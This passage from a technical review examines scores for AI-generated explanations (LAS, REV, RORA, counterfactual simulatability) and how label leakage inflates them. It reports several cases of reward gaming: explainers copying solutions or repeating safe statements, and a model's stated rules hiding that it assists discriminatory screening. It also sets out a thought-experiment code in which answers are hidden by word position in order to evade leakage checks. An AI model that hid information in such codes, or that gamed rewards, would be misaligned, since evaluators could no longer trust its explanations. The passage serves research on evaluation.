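### Training explanations to help without leaking

Hase and colleagues also tried to improve explanations by training on a version of the score. LAS counts right and wrong predictions, which gives a model no smooth signal to follow, so they used the simulator's probabilities instead. In one version, each explanation earns the reward

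r = α · p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | e)

Here ŷ is the task model's output, and p is the probability that the simulator assigns to ŷ. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator when it has the input, and the second penalizes those that reveal the output even without the input. The weight α was 0.8.

With that weight, the penalty is mild. An explanation that states the output makes both probabilities 1 and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an explanation reveals nothing alone, so that the simulator gives the output a probability of one third, it earns more than 0.6 only if it raises the output's probability above 83% when the simulator also sees the input. If that probability is already 70% without an explanation, a modestly helpful explanation earns less than one that just states the output.

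The task model also continued to learn from correct answers and human explanations, and the simulator trained alongside it. Hase and colleagues tried this reward with reinforcement learning, but training was unstable and several scores fell. MT-RA's score on CQA dropped to −9.15.

They had more success with ordinary gradient training, using logarithms of the same probabilities and treating the choice of each word as if it varied smoothly. Leakage in MT-RA's explanations on CQA fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, while LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. That rise was not statistically significant. Of the four changes in LAS, only MT-RE's improvement on SNLI, from −15.83 to −10.08, was significant.

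Even that improvement is doubtful. Without any of this training, the other two seeds had scored −5.55 and −4.66, both better than −10.08. Hase and colleagues ran the game with only one seed because it required so much computation, so they can't rule out that the score seemed to improve only because that seed started unusually low. The fall in leakage shows that the penalty had an effect, but there is little evidence that the explanations became more informative.

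Training the explainer and simulator together also recreates the conditions under which selectors developed codes. Hase and colleagues warn that it may increase "pragmatic drift", in which models come to interpret each other's messages better than people do. They trained a new, larger simulator for the final evaluation, but it also learned from the trained explainer's explanations, so it could have picked up the same code.

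### An answer that only the question unlocks

The leakage test hides the input, so it can detect only answers that the simulator can work out without the input. An explanation such as "the second option" seems to reveal the answer only when read with the question. Whether the test would miss it depends on exactly what the simulator is given.

The published code, *LAS NL Explanations* (Hase, 2020), removes the question on CQA but keeps the list of answer options in order, so "the second option" would count as leaking. On SNLI it removes both sentences, but the three possible labels are the same for every case, so a simulator could learn what "the second option" means there too.

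A slightly more elaborate code could escape the leakage adjustment. This is a thought experiment based on the formula and the code, not an experimental result. Suppose an explainer always mentions one word from the question, taken from the beginning to signal the first option, the middle for the second, or the end for the third. The marathon question opens with runners who feel "fatigued", says halfway through that some have "pushed" themselves too hard, and ends by asking what they might be "prone" to. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, in that order. To signal exhaustion, the explainer writes "think about what people are prone to". Someone who sees only this sentence and the options has little reason to prefer any option. Someone who also has the question and knows the code can find "prone" near the end and choose the third option.

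This is a written form of the first-word, last-word code that Yu and colleagues described for selected words. It would score very well on LAS. Suppose the simulator is right 70% of the time without explanations and always right when it can use the code. With the question hidden, it can only guess, so it is right by luck in a third of cases, and those count as leaking. If the lucky guesses are unrelated to question difficulty, the explanations raise accuracy by 30 points in both the leaking and nonleaking groups, and LAS is 30, about twice the human score on CQA. The code would also earn a higher training reward, 0.8 − 0.067 = 0.73, compared with 0.6 for stating the answer.

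The code works only if the simulator learns it. T5-Base might not, but each simulator trains on thousands of explanations from the explainer it later evaluates, so it could learn the code. EVAL-X avoids this problem by never training on the explainer's selections. A simulator trained on explanations from other sources would have similar protection, though it might also misinterpret explanations that contain no code but are written in an unfamiliar style.

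There is no simple way to tighten the leakage test against such codes, because the explanations that LAS is meant to reward also reveal little on their own and become useful when read with the question. For example, "It happens when the body runs out of energy" is a fair hint for a question about marathon runners, but without the question it could refer to several things. The simulator's predictions alone can't distinguish a good hint from a good code. Hase and colleagues' explainers learned mainly by imitating human explanations, so an elaborate code is unlikely in their experiments. The risk would be greater for an explainer trained mainly on the score.

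### Problems with the two-group average

LAS also has a weakness that doesn't depend on explanations hiding the label in a code. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, question how averaging over the leaking and non-leaking groups solves the problem of leakage, especially when explanations trivially give the label away. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. They argue that if all but one leak, the score will be high.

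In the leaking group, the simulator has the leaked answer only when it is given the explanation. The gain in that group therefore still includes the full benefit of reading the answer, and averaging the two groups only halves it.

Suppose again that the simulator is right 70% of the time without explanations, close to the 68.84% that T5-Base scores on CQA, and that an explainer states the answer in nine cases out of ten and writes something useless in the tenth. The gain is about 30 points in the leaking group and 0 in the other, so LAS is about 15, close to the 14.73 that human explanations scored on CQA.

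LAS is less predictable in Pruthi and colleagues' limiting case than they suggest. With a single non-leaking explanation, LAS₀ can only be −100, 0 or 100. If the leaking group gains 30 points, LAS is −35, 15 or 65, depending on the simulator's predictions for that one example.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, tested for this weakness on a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the first sentence. They made bad explanations by withholding information from the explainer. An explainer given only the label could do little more than produce phrases typical of that label. For example, "A is a B" usually appears with implication and "A is not a B" with contradiction.

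Label-only explanations, which couldn't refer to the case, scored 0.068 on LAS, compared with 0.047 for explanations written with all the information. The difference is about two percentage points and may not be consistent, given how much LAS varies between training runs. But a score that controlled properly for leakage should have put the label-only explanations well below the others. LAS did give low scores to explanations written from the sentence alone (−0.035) or the picture alone (−0.063), so it penalized missing information except when the explainer knew the label.

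Sia and colleagues also object that the score depends on an outside simulator, so the same model and explanation can get different scores from different simulators. The result with RoBERTa supports this objection.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) is more favourable to LAS. It reports that generated explanations lowered a simulator's accuracy on CoS-E from 57.0% to 43.9%, and suggests that LAS might measure such explanations better because it weights leaking and non-leaking ones equally. Equal weighting wouldn't necessarily help, though, because LAS will also be negative if the explanations mislead the simulator in both groups. LAS has remained in use, and *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applied it to the reasoning that large language models write when prompted.

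### Whether leaking is a fault

Hase and colleagues respond to some of these objections by saying that they never meant to punish leakage, only to measure the content that comes with it. This explains why LAS keeps the leaking group instead of discarding it. But most explanations are in that group, and the response doesn't show how to separate their content from the answers they leak.

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that a good score for how consistent an explanation is with the model's output should rank the bare label above every other explanation, since nothing is more consistent with an output than the output itself. The label then serves as a reference point, which is useful because nobody knows the right score for an ordinary explanation.

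They found that no existing score of this kind met all their requirements, which also include sensitivity to changes in meaning and stable results regardless of the task model's accuracy. They attribute this to the simulators' pretraining, because it is hard to isolate what an explanation contributed when the simulator has already learned a lot about the task. Simulators without pretraining did much better at ranking the label first and at giving stable results.

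An explainer that always states the model's output would perfectly meet Chan and colleagues' first requirement, consistency, yet LAS can't score it. Consistency is reasonable to check, since an explanation that argues for a different answer is clearly faulty. But a bare label doesn't explain why the model chose it, and Chan and colleagues say that consistency gives only a narrow view of a model's reasoning. Later measures, such as *RORA* (2024), aim for scores that leaked labels can't inflate, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests explanations on altered questions.

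### Hiding the explanation during the test

Pruthi and colleagues propose to avoid label leakage by withholding explanations at test time. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples, with or without explanations attached, and then predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs. An answer hidden in a training explanation can't help with a new input, and it adds nothing during training because the student already sees the teacher's output.

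One test on film reviews used an explainer that encoded the teacher's output by position, highlighting the first 10% of the words if the output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. The student learned by directing its attention to the highlighted words. After 1,000 training reviews, it agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews when trained without explanations, 82.8% when trained with the code, and 93.9% when trained with the words the teacher attended to most. The code would have scored perfectly on many tests that show the student explanations for the new reviews.

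The result was less clear with a weaker student. The code raised its agreement from 71.1% to 77.4%, but random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on the code. The method is also hard to use with people. When 30 crowd workers replaced the student, those who had seen random highlights did best, at 75%, compared with 68% and 69% for two real methods, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

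Pruthi and colleagues tested only highlighted words and left written explanations to later work. Poché and colleagues included them, because a language model can read explanations in its prompt before it predicts new cases. Withholding explanations from the test cases did not prevent leakage in their study. The explainer that only named the predicted class still revealed what each anonymous tag stood for, and the simulator could use this on every new case.

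The explanations made little difference when the simulator could see the class names. One task was to classify short biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method's explanation of "dentist" listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class, while another's listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method. It could evidently recognize a dentist without an explanation, and telling it to imitate the task model generally lowered its score.

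Poché and colleagues recommend that every evaluation with hidden class names include an explainer that only leaks the label, so that researchers can check whether real explanations beat it. For LAS, this baseline would sometimes have to omit the answer, because LAS is undefined for an explainer that always states the answer. The explainer that gives a blank explanation in one case out of ten would work. It would score about 15 on CQA, and only the human explanations in Hase and colleagues' table roughly match that score.

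## REV and RORA: measuring what a rationale adds to the label

LAS still gives an explanation some credit when the simulator only copies the answer from it. Two later scores, REV and RORA, are designed to withhold that credit. Both use an evaluator's probabilities instead of whether its answers are correct.

### Usable information

Both scores measure usable information, which is how much a text reduces a particular kind of model's uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is defined as if the reader had unlimited computing power, so an encrypted answer has high mutual information with the label but no usable information for a model that can't decrypt it. To estimate usable information, researchers train one model with the text and another without it, then compare their log-likelihoods on new cases.

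The result depends on what the second model sees instead. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, point out that if it sees only the question, a sentence that joins the question to the answer will look very informative. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", such a sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They call this a vacuous rationale and use it as the baseline:

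REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the label, r is the rationale, and b is the vacuous rationale, which a language model generates from the question and the label. The evaluator g′ takes only b as input, while g takes b and r. Chen and colleagues train both evaluators on correct answers and human explanations.

Suppose that g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 50%. The table shows what three rationales might score, using invented probabilities.

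| Rationale | Probability from g | REV |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold slows the growth of mould." | 80% | 0.47 |
| The vacuous sentence again | 50% | 0 |
| "Mushrooms grow in damp cellars." | 20% | −0.92 |

### What REV rewards

Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a set of detailed human explanations for commonsense questions. The human explanations had an average REV score of 0.79. Explanations from a T5 model averaged 0.78 when the model was given the correct answer, 0.58 when it answered first and then explained, and 0.56 when it explained first. Crowd workers rated how much information the explanations added on 230 questions, and their ratings put the four sources in the same order.

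LAS and RQ ("rationale quality") both reversed the order of the last two and gave high scores to the vacuous sentences. RQ is the gain in an evaluator's accuracy on the correct answer when it is also given the rationale.

REV measures whether a rationale supports the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Step-by-step reasoning from two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA only 59%. This is appropriate for explaining a model's output, but the score can't be used to judge accuracy.

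The baseline's vacuous sentence already contains the answer, but neither evaluator is given the original question or its answer options. Part of the evaluator's task is therefore to identify which phrase in the sentence is the answer, and a rationale may score higher by repeating that phrase. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" scored 0.34 as an explanation of why old pictures are kept in the attic. A human explanation that people travel to space in a specially designed vehicle, called a space shuttle, scored 0.32.

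They also scored 250 sentences from a knowledge base that contained the answer but didn't necessarily explain it. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same answers. Individual scores can be odd, though. "Bark is covering" scored −4.37 as an explanation of how dogs communicate. "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as an explanation of where to put a car near a house, close to the human explanation's 0.48.

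*RORA*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, identifies a more basic problem. If the vacuous sentence gives the answer away completely, g′ is already certain and no rationale can add anything. Merely repeating the question also earned a REV score of 0.436 in their experiments, because the evaluators hadn't seen the question. Human explanations on ECQA scored only 0.284.

### How RORA discounts the leak

RORA has four steps and uses the question alone as its baseline. It is meant to keep the evaluator from relying on anything in the rationale that gives the label away, including the answer itself, paraphrases of it, and wording typical of one label.

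1. A small model learns to guess the label from the rationale alone. Integrated gradients then estimate how much each word contributed to the guesses, averaged over the whole dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaks.
2. A language model blanks out these words and fills the gaps once for each possible label. A rationale ending in "The answer is True" gets one version that ends in "True" and another that ends in "False". The correct label attached to the case stays the same.
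3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct label from the question and the rationale, using all the versions.
4. The score is the evaluator's average log-likelihood on the original, unedited test rationales, minus that of a model that sees only the questions.

Jiang and colleagues want the first model to be small and lightly trained because it can then learn shortcuts but probably can't learn to use an argument. If it can predict the label from certain words, those words are likely to be a shortcut.

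The third step adds a penalty from invariant risk minimization. The penalty grows if making the evaluator uniformly more or less confident would improve its predictions on any one set of versions. In the set where every rationale ends in "True", an evaluator that relies on this word is far too confident, because many of the correct labels are "False". Training therefore makes the evaluator rely more on parts of the rationale that predict the label equally well in every set.

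The gaps left by deleting suspicious words can reveal what was there, so this simpler approach can still leak the label. English puts negation after an auxiliary verb, so in "A horse ___ fit in a car", the form "fit" instead of "fits" hints at a missing "does not". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models exploit such hints, much as image classifiers learn to use the shape of the pixels that ROAR removes. Training on both intact and blanked rationales doesn't solve this either, because the evaluator can learn to use the leak when it is present and the argument when it isn't. This strategy is the best one for both sets, so training doesn't penalize it.

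### Planted leaks

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. For example, the human rationale for whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride them. The researchers compared such rationales with three versions that leak the label: the rationale plus a sentence stating the answer, a restatement of the question and answer, and the answer alone.

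| Score | Human | Human plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without leak removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

A good score should be similar for the first two columns and much lower for the last two. Only the full versions of RORA do this. Without leak removal, stating the answer scores 0.673, nearly the whole uncertainty of an evenly split yes-or-no label. REV ranks the bare answer first and the human facts last. The bare answer reveals the label completely, so its REV score of 0.147 suggests that the vacuous sentence left very little for any rationale to add.

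RORA removes most of the leak, but not all. With T5 as the evaluator, the bare answer still scores a third as high as the human facts. With DeBERTa, another language model, that falls to about 6%, and the same human facts yield more than three times as much usable information. Scores from different evaluators are therefore not comparable.

On ECQA, where each question has its own five options, RORA gave human explanations a score of 1.30, or 1.33 with the answer added. The restatement scored 0.325 and the bare answer 0.025. REV also ranked these roughly correctly, while LAS ranked the bare answer first. However, RORA scored the restatement almost as high as the human explanations from CoS-E, which got 0.398 and are known to be of lower quality.

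The high score for ECQA's human explanations should also be treated with some caution. One explanation justifies Rio de Janeiro as the town known for disco by saying that it is, then dismissing the other options in turn. An evaluator could learn to choose the option that the explanation doesn't dismiss, without learning anything about disco. This pattern is harder to find than a fixed sentence such as "The answer is True", and the planted leaks don't test for it.

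The results also depend on two settings. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for suspicious words from 0.1 to 0.01, the DeBERTa version's score for restatements fell to about zero. Strengthening the invariance penalty helped up to a point, but a very strong penalty made the evaluator ignore nearly everything, which pushed all the scores towards zero. The ranking was stable over a fairly wide range between these extremes. Someone applying RORA to a new dataset could plant their own leaks to check that the settings work there.

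### Agreement with people

To compare RORA with human judgment, Jiang and colleagues had four language models write rationales for 229 StrategyQA questions. Three crowd workers rated each rationale from −1 (doesn't support the answer) to 3 (adds sufficient new information).

| Author of rationale | People | RORA | RORA without leak removal | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | 0.501 | −0.066 | 0.161 |
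| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 0.412 | −0.083 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | 0.155 | −0.035 | 0.084 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.102 | −0.013 | 0.027 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as people do, but so do RQ and the version of RORA without leak removal. The ranking is therefore better evidence for using an evaluator that sees the question than for finding and rewriting leaks. For individual rationales, RORA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. Jiang and colleagues don't report this correlation for the version without leak removal, so it is unclear how much leak removal contributed.

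The crowd workers were also instructed to give no credit for repeating the question and answer. Their ratings are therefore a suitable standard for RORA, but they don't show whether a rationale reflects how the model reached its answer. People would give a high rating to a true, informative argument that the model never used, and it would probably get a high RORA score too.

### Honest words and hidden codes

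Words that are typical of a label can also be real evidence for it. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) includes a StrategyQA question about whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The rationale is that the museum is in New York, over 6,000 miles from Tokyo. If large distances usually accompany the answer "no", the small model may flag "6,000 miles". The language model might then write a short distance in the "yes" version, and the evaluator would learn to ignore the distance, even though it settles the question.

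Jiang and colleagues reply that flagging too many words does little harm, because the language model can usually restore a wrongly flagged word from the question and the surrounding text. They acknowledge that this holds only for words that don't correlate strongly with the label, which excludes the Tokyo case. EVAL-X has the opposite weakness, since it gives full credit to a word typical of the label, such as "masterpiece", regardless of how the explainer chose it.

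RORA can also miss a leak that the small model can't detect. In the earlier thought experiment about LAS, an explainer signals the right option by mentioning a word from the beginning, middle or end of the question. The small model doesn't get the question as input, so it can't detect this code. RORA's evaluator does get the question, and it trains on rationales from the explainer under test, so it could learn the code and count it as new information. The original form of REV is less exposed to this problem because its evaluators train on human explanations.

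### Stronger evaluators

The main tests of both scores used evaluators such as T5 and DeBERTa, and no study appears to have repeated them with current language models. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024), which used REV to check whether rationales helped a model rewrite negative thoughts, cites evidence that pretrained language models can compute REV as well as specially trained ones. Using a pretrained model would take less compute and would keep the evaluator from learning patterns specific to an explainer.

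But a stronger evaluator may already answer correctly without a rationale, as the simulators that Poché and colleagues tested often did. Explanations could help more on cases where those simulators did worse without them. If RORA's evaluator can answer the question unaided, a rationale can remove almost no uncertainty. A score near zero could then mean either that the rationale is empty or that the evaluator could already answer without it.

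*Believing without Seeing* (2025) uses GPT-4o instead of training an evaluator. GPT-4o lists any information in a rationale that goes beyond restating the answer, and the rationale counts as informative if the list isn't empty. This catches rationales that only restate the answer, but a rationale can pass by including one irrelevant fact. The paper checks plausibility and agreement with the image separately.

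### Training on the score

Chen et al. and Jiang et al. designed REV and RORA to compare existing rationales, and no published work appears to have trained an explainer on either score. In REV, the term log g′(y | b) depends only on the question and the label, so subtracting it doesn't change which of the explainer's possible rationales scores highest. The formula therefore suggests that training on REV would reward any text that raises the probability g assigns to the label, and on StrategyQA "The answer is True" already scores higher than real facts. RORA's baseline is also the same for every rationale, so its only protection against leakage is the evaluator's training. If that evaluator stayed fixed, the explainer could learn to use wording that the small model had never flagged, such as "the claim holds up".

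The closest experiment is in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025). A 7-billion-parameter explainer model is given a mathematics or coding problem with its solution and writes an explanation for a student model. One part of the explainer's reward is the log-likelihood that the student assigns to the solution when given the problem and the explanation. This part differs from RORA's score without leak removal only in the constant baseline and some extra weight on the student's least certain word. The other part penalizes each word of the explanation to which the student assigns a low probability when it isn't given the solution.

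Without the penalty, the explainer learned to copy the solution into the explanation. New students trained on these explanations were tested on other problems, where a copied solution doesn't help. They averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, below the 39.2% they would have scored with no training. When the explainer was trained with the penalty, the students averaged 49.5%.

The full penalty adds a small term for the worst word to an average over all the words. Without the terms for the worst word, the explainer padded its text with repetitions, which diluted the penalty for difficult steps. Its explanations became almost twice as long as the reasoning that Cetin and colleagues used for comparison, which came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. Students trained on the padded explanations still averaged 47.4%, so padding hurt their performance far less than copying did.

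Ramnath and colleagues trained a smaller explainer with several rewards, one of which measured how much the rationale raised an evaluator's probability for the correct answer. That reward doesn't adjust for leakage, but the explainer also had to write plausible, non-repetitive text and answer correctly, and it didn't see the answer beforehand. People preferred its rationales to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model on 67% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset. The researchers didn't measure leakage. A different reward, for factual correctness, failed because the model learned to repeat safe statements, such as writing twice that a snow leopard is a cat when asked whether it can swim.

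Other researchers try to prevent leaks by withholding the answer from the explainer. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) leaves the decision out of the explainer's prompt so that the explainer can't simply restate it, although an explainer can often infer the decision from the context. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that withholding the answer helps. A model that was given the answer stated it early in 47.4% of its reasoning texts, compared with 26.6% when it wasn't. Instructing the model to derive the answer first lowered the 47.4% rate to 36.0%.

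*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) adds a leak penalty to the reward. It trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them, and applies a fixed penalty when a rewrite makes the correct answer easier for a judge model to predict by more than a set threshold. A rewrite can therefore leak up to the threshold without penalty. A rewrite that crosses the threshold by clarifying the question also receives the full penalty.

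## Predicting the model's answer to a different question

REV and RORA try to subtract whatever an explanation gains by revealing the answer. Counterfactual simulatability instead changes the question, so that knowing the original answer helps less. A simulator reads an explanation of the model's answer to one question, then predicts the model's answer to a changed one. Suppose a model answers that a cheetah could not outrun a car, and the simulator must predict its answer about a sports car. The explanation "Cars can go faster than 70 miles an hour" helps because the same reason applies to the sports car, while "The answer is no" helps only if the model's answers to the two questions tend to agree.

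### Why the baseline needs the first answer

The model often gives the same answer to the original question and the changed one. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, split evenly, and the model's two answers match 80% of the time. A simulator that knows nothing about the subject and sees neither the first answer nor an explanation is right 50% of the time. If it reads an explanation that only restates the first answer, it can copy that answer and be right 80% of the time.

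The table compares this empty explanation with a useful one that lets the simulator detect half the cases where the answer changes, with no false alarms.

| Explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain if the baseline lacks the first answer | Gain if the baseline includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the answer | 80% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Reveals half of the changes | 90% | 40 points | 10 points |

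The empty explanation scores three-quarters as high as the useful one against the weaker baseline, but its score drops to zero when the baseline includes the first answer.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* builds this into a two-phase protocol. The predictor P makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it, and the score is the difference:

Δ = Score(P(x, y, e, x′), y′) − Score(P(x, y, x′), y′)

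Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, e is the explanation, x′ is the changed input, and y′ is the model's actual answer to x′. Since y appears in both terms, restating it in the explanation adds nothing.

The study used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. Three small language models answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

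| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written with the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential sentence and word, paraphrased | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

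These gains may be weaker evidence about the models than they seem. In the formula, the predictor gets the whole input, including the passage. But the prompts in the paper's appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, in the second phase, the explanation. If the predictor never saw the passage, an explanation could help just by quoting some of it. In one example, the predictor without an explanation gave 1890 as the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" that the passage doesn't mention, which is hard to understand if it had seen the passage.

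Two more results suggest that most of the benefit comes from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers. A randomly chosen sentence from the passage improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 4.5 points. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for its own. The paraphrases may have done badly because they kept what supported the first answer and dropped details that might be needed to answer a second question.

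Giving the baseline predictor the model's first answer removes one leak, but it doesn't guarantee that the gain from the explanation comes from learning about the model. The predictor also needs all the other information the model had.

### People gained much less than model judges

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the two phases with both people and language models, on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-up questions. The other four came from controlled edits, such as changing "all" to "some", replacing a term with a synonym, or adding a relevant fact.

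Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to seven follow-ups for each of 50 questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's answer to the follow-up.

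The model judges seemed to benefit much more than the volunteers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, and about 15 points for GPT-4.1. But the model judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose yes or no.

Counting declined questions as wrong makes a large difference. In one setting, where GPT-3.5 read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. About half of the measured gain in this setting therefore came from answering more questions.

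The explanations made the judges less likely to repeat the first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, the share of predictions that repeated it fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on follow-ups written by language models. The drop was usually smaller on the edited questions, so the measured value of an explanation depends heavily on how the follow-ups are written.

### Simulators that already know the task

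A simulator may also predict well because it can do the task itself. Poché and colleagues studied this with a related test, in which a language model reads examples of a classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. Simulators given only the class names could often guess these decisions, including some of the mistakes. On several datasets, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

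Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators almost always gave the correct label, whatever else was in the prompt. Three of the four simulators showed small gains from explanations and agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse pattern. Explanations helped most clearly on sets of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own. Poché and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that simulators ignore explanations, since the explanations may have contained little new information.

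One remedy is to replace class names with anonymous tags, such as Class_0 for "surgeon", so that a simulator without examples can only guess. But as the earlier test with bare class names showed, an explanation can then raise its score by revealing what each tag means. Anonymous tags also work only for tasks with a fixed set of classes, since an open question about a passage has no class name to hide.

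Another option is to choose cases where the simulator would mispredict the task model's answer if it relied on its own knowledge. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the task model gets wrong. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, keep only the model-written follow-ups on which the simulator and the task model disagree about the correct answer.

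### Training the reasoning to predict changed answers

Hase and Potts use the test as a training signal. The explanation is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, and the changed question omits the cue. The training cues altered the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 35% of general-knowledge questions.

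A simulator predicts the model's answer to the changed question twice, once with the model's reasoning and once with only its original answer. Training makes reasoning more likely if the prediction made with it is right, and less likely if that prediction is wrong. Cases where only one of the two predictions is right get a weight of 5. If the prediction made with the reasoning is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.

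The simulator is an ordinary language model that never trains on the explanations, so it can't develop a code with the explainer the way jointly trained predictors did. The explainer could still learn wording that happens to sway the simulator's predictions.

For cues, they measure success with the G-mean, the square root of the product of two rates: the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator correctly identifies, and the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies. In the 80% example above, copying the first answer would score 0 and the useful explanation would score 0.71.

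Training gpt-oss-120b raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, the simulator identified 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Without the reasoning, the simulator hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text. The improvement also carried over to cues that were absent from training and, in a smaller model, to three other datasets. Training mostly failed to help with cues against an option. In an experiment with the larger Qwen3 model, the G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these cues and from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

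Gains on model-written follow-ups were much smaller. The simulator's advantage from having the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On everyday ethics and law, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, so the simulator without the reasoning improved too. There was no gain on MMLU's general-knowledge questions.

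### Training a model to describe its own rules

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a general rule instead of the reasons for one answer. Llama 3.1 8B describes how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving privacy, and responds to a request from that category, writing each without seeing the other.

The reward φ comes from eight jurors, all copies of the same model with different ethical instructions. Each gives a probability that the response follows the rule, and φ is the average. Training can use φ to change the rules, the responses or both.

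Changing the rules made them much better at predicting Llama's refusals. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote requests that Llama would refuse according to the stated rule, and Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36% before the change. Llama still complied with 99% of the requests that the rule allowed.

The requests that Gemini writes from the rules partly explain the first of these results. After training, the rules tended to name extreme harms. One rule on existential risk prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, so Gemini asked how to engineer a highly lethal virus. Most safety-trained models would refuse that anyway, so the test is easier than it would be for a rule that makes a finer distinction.

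Another evaluation avoids this problem by using the same 400 borderline requests for every version. Its score is a normalized gain, (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₁ is Gemini's accuracy with the rule and A₀ is its accuracy without it. The gain rose from −0.09 before training to 0.81 after. Gemini's accuracy without the rule was about 73% both times, so its accuracy with the rule rose from roughly 71% to 95%. This improvement in prediction is real, but it could still come from a crude hint. A rule that names only extreme harms implies that Llama will comply with everything else, and if Llama complied with nearly all 400 requests, that hint alone would be enough to predict its answers accurately.

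The examples in the paper support this worry. One user asked for help spotting minority applicants who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". Llama's original rule prohibited discriminatory content, but Llama offered to help, and φ was 0. After explanation training, Llama still offered to help, but its rule for such requests now prohibited suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, and φ was 1. The jurors had instructions to reject irrelevant rules, but they may have accepted this one because it began by naming the category of request. The new rule is consistent with Llama's behaviour and more accurate than the old one, but a reader would not learn from it that Llama helps with discriminatory screening.

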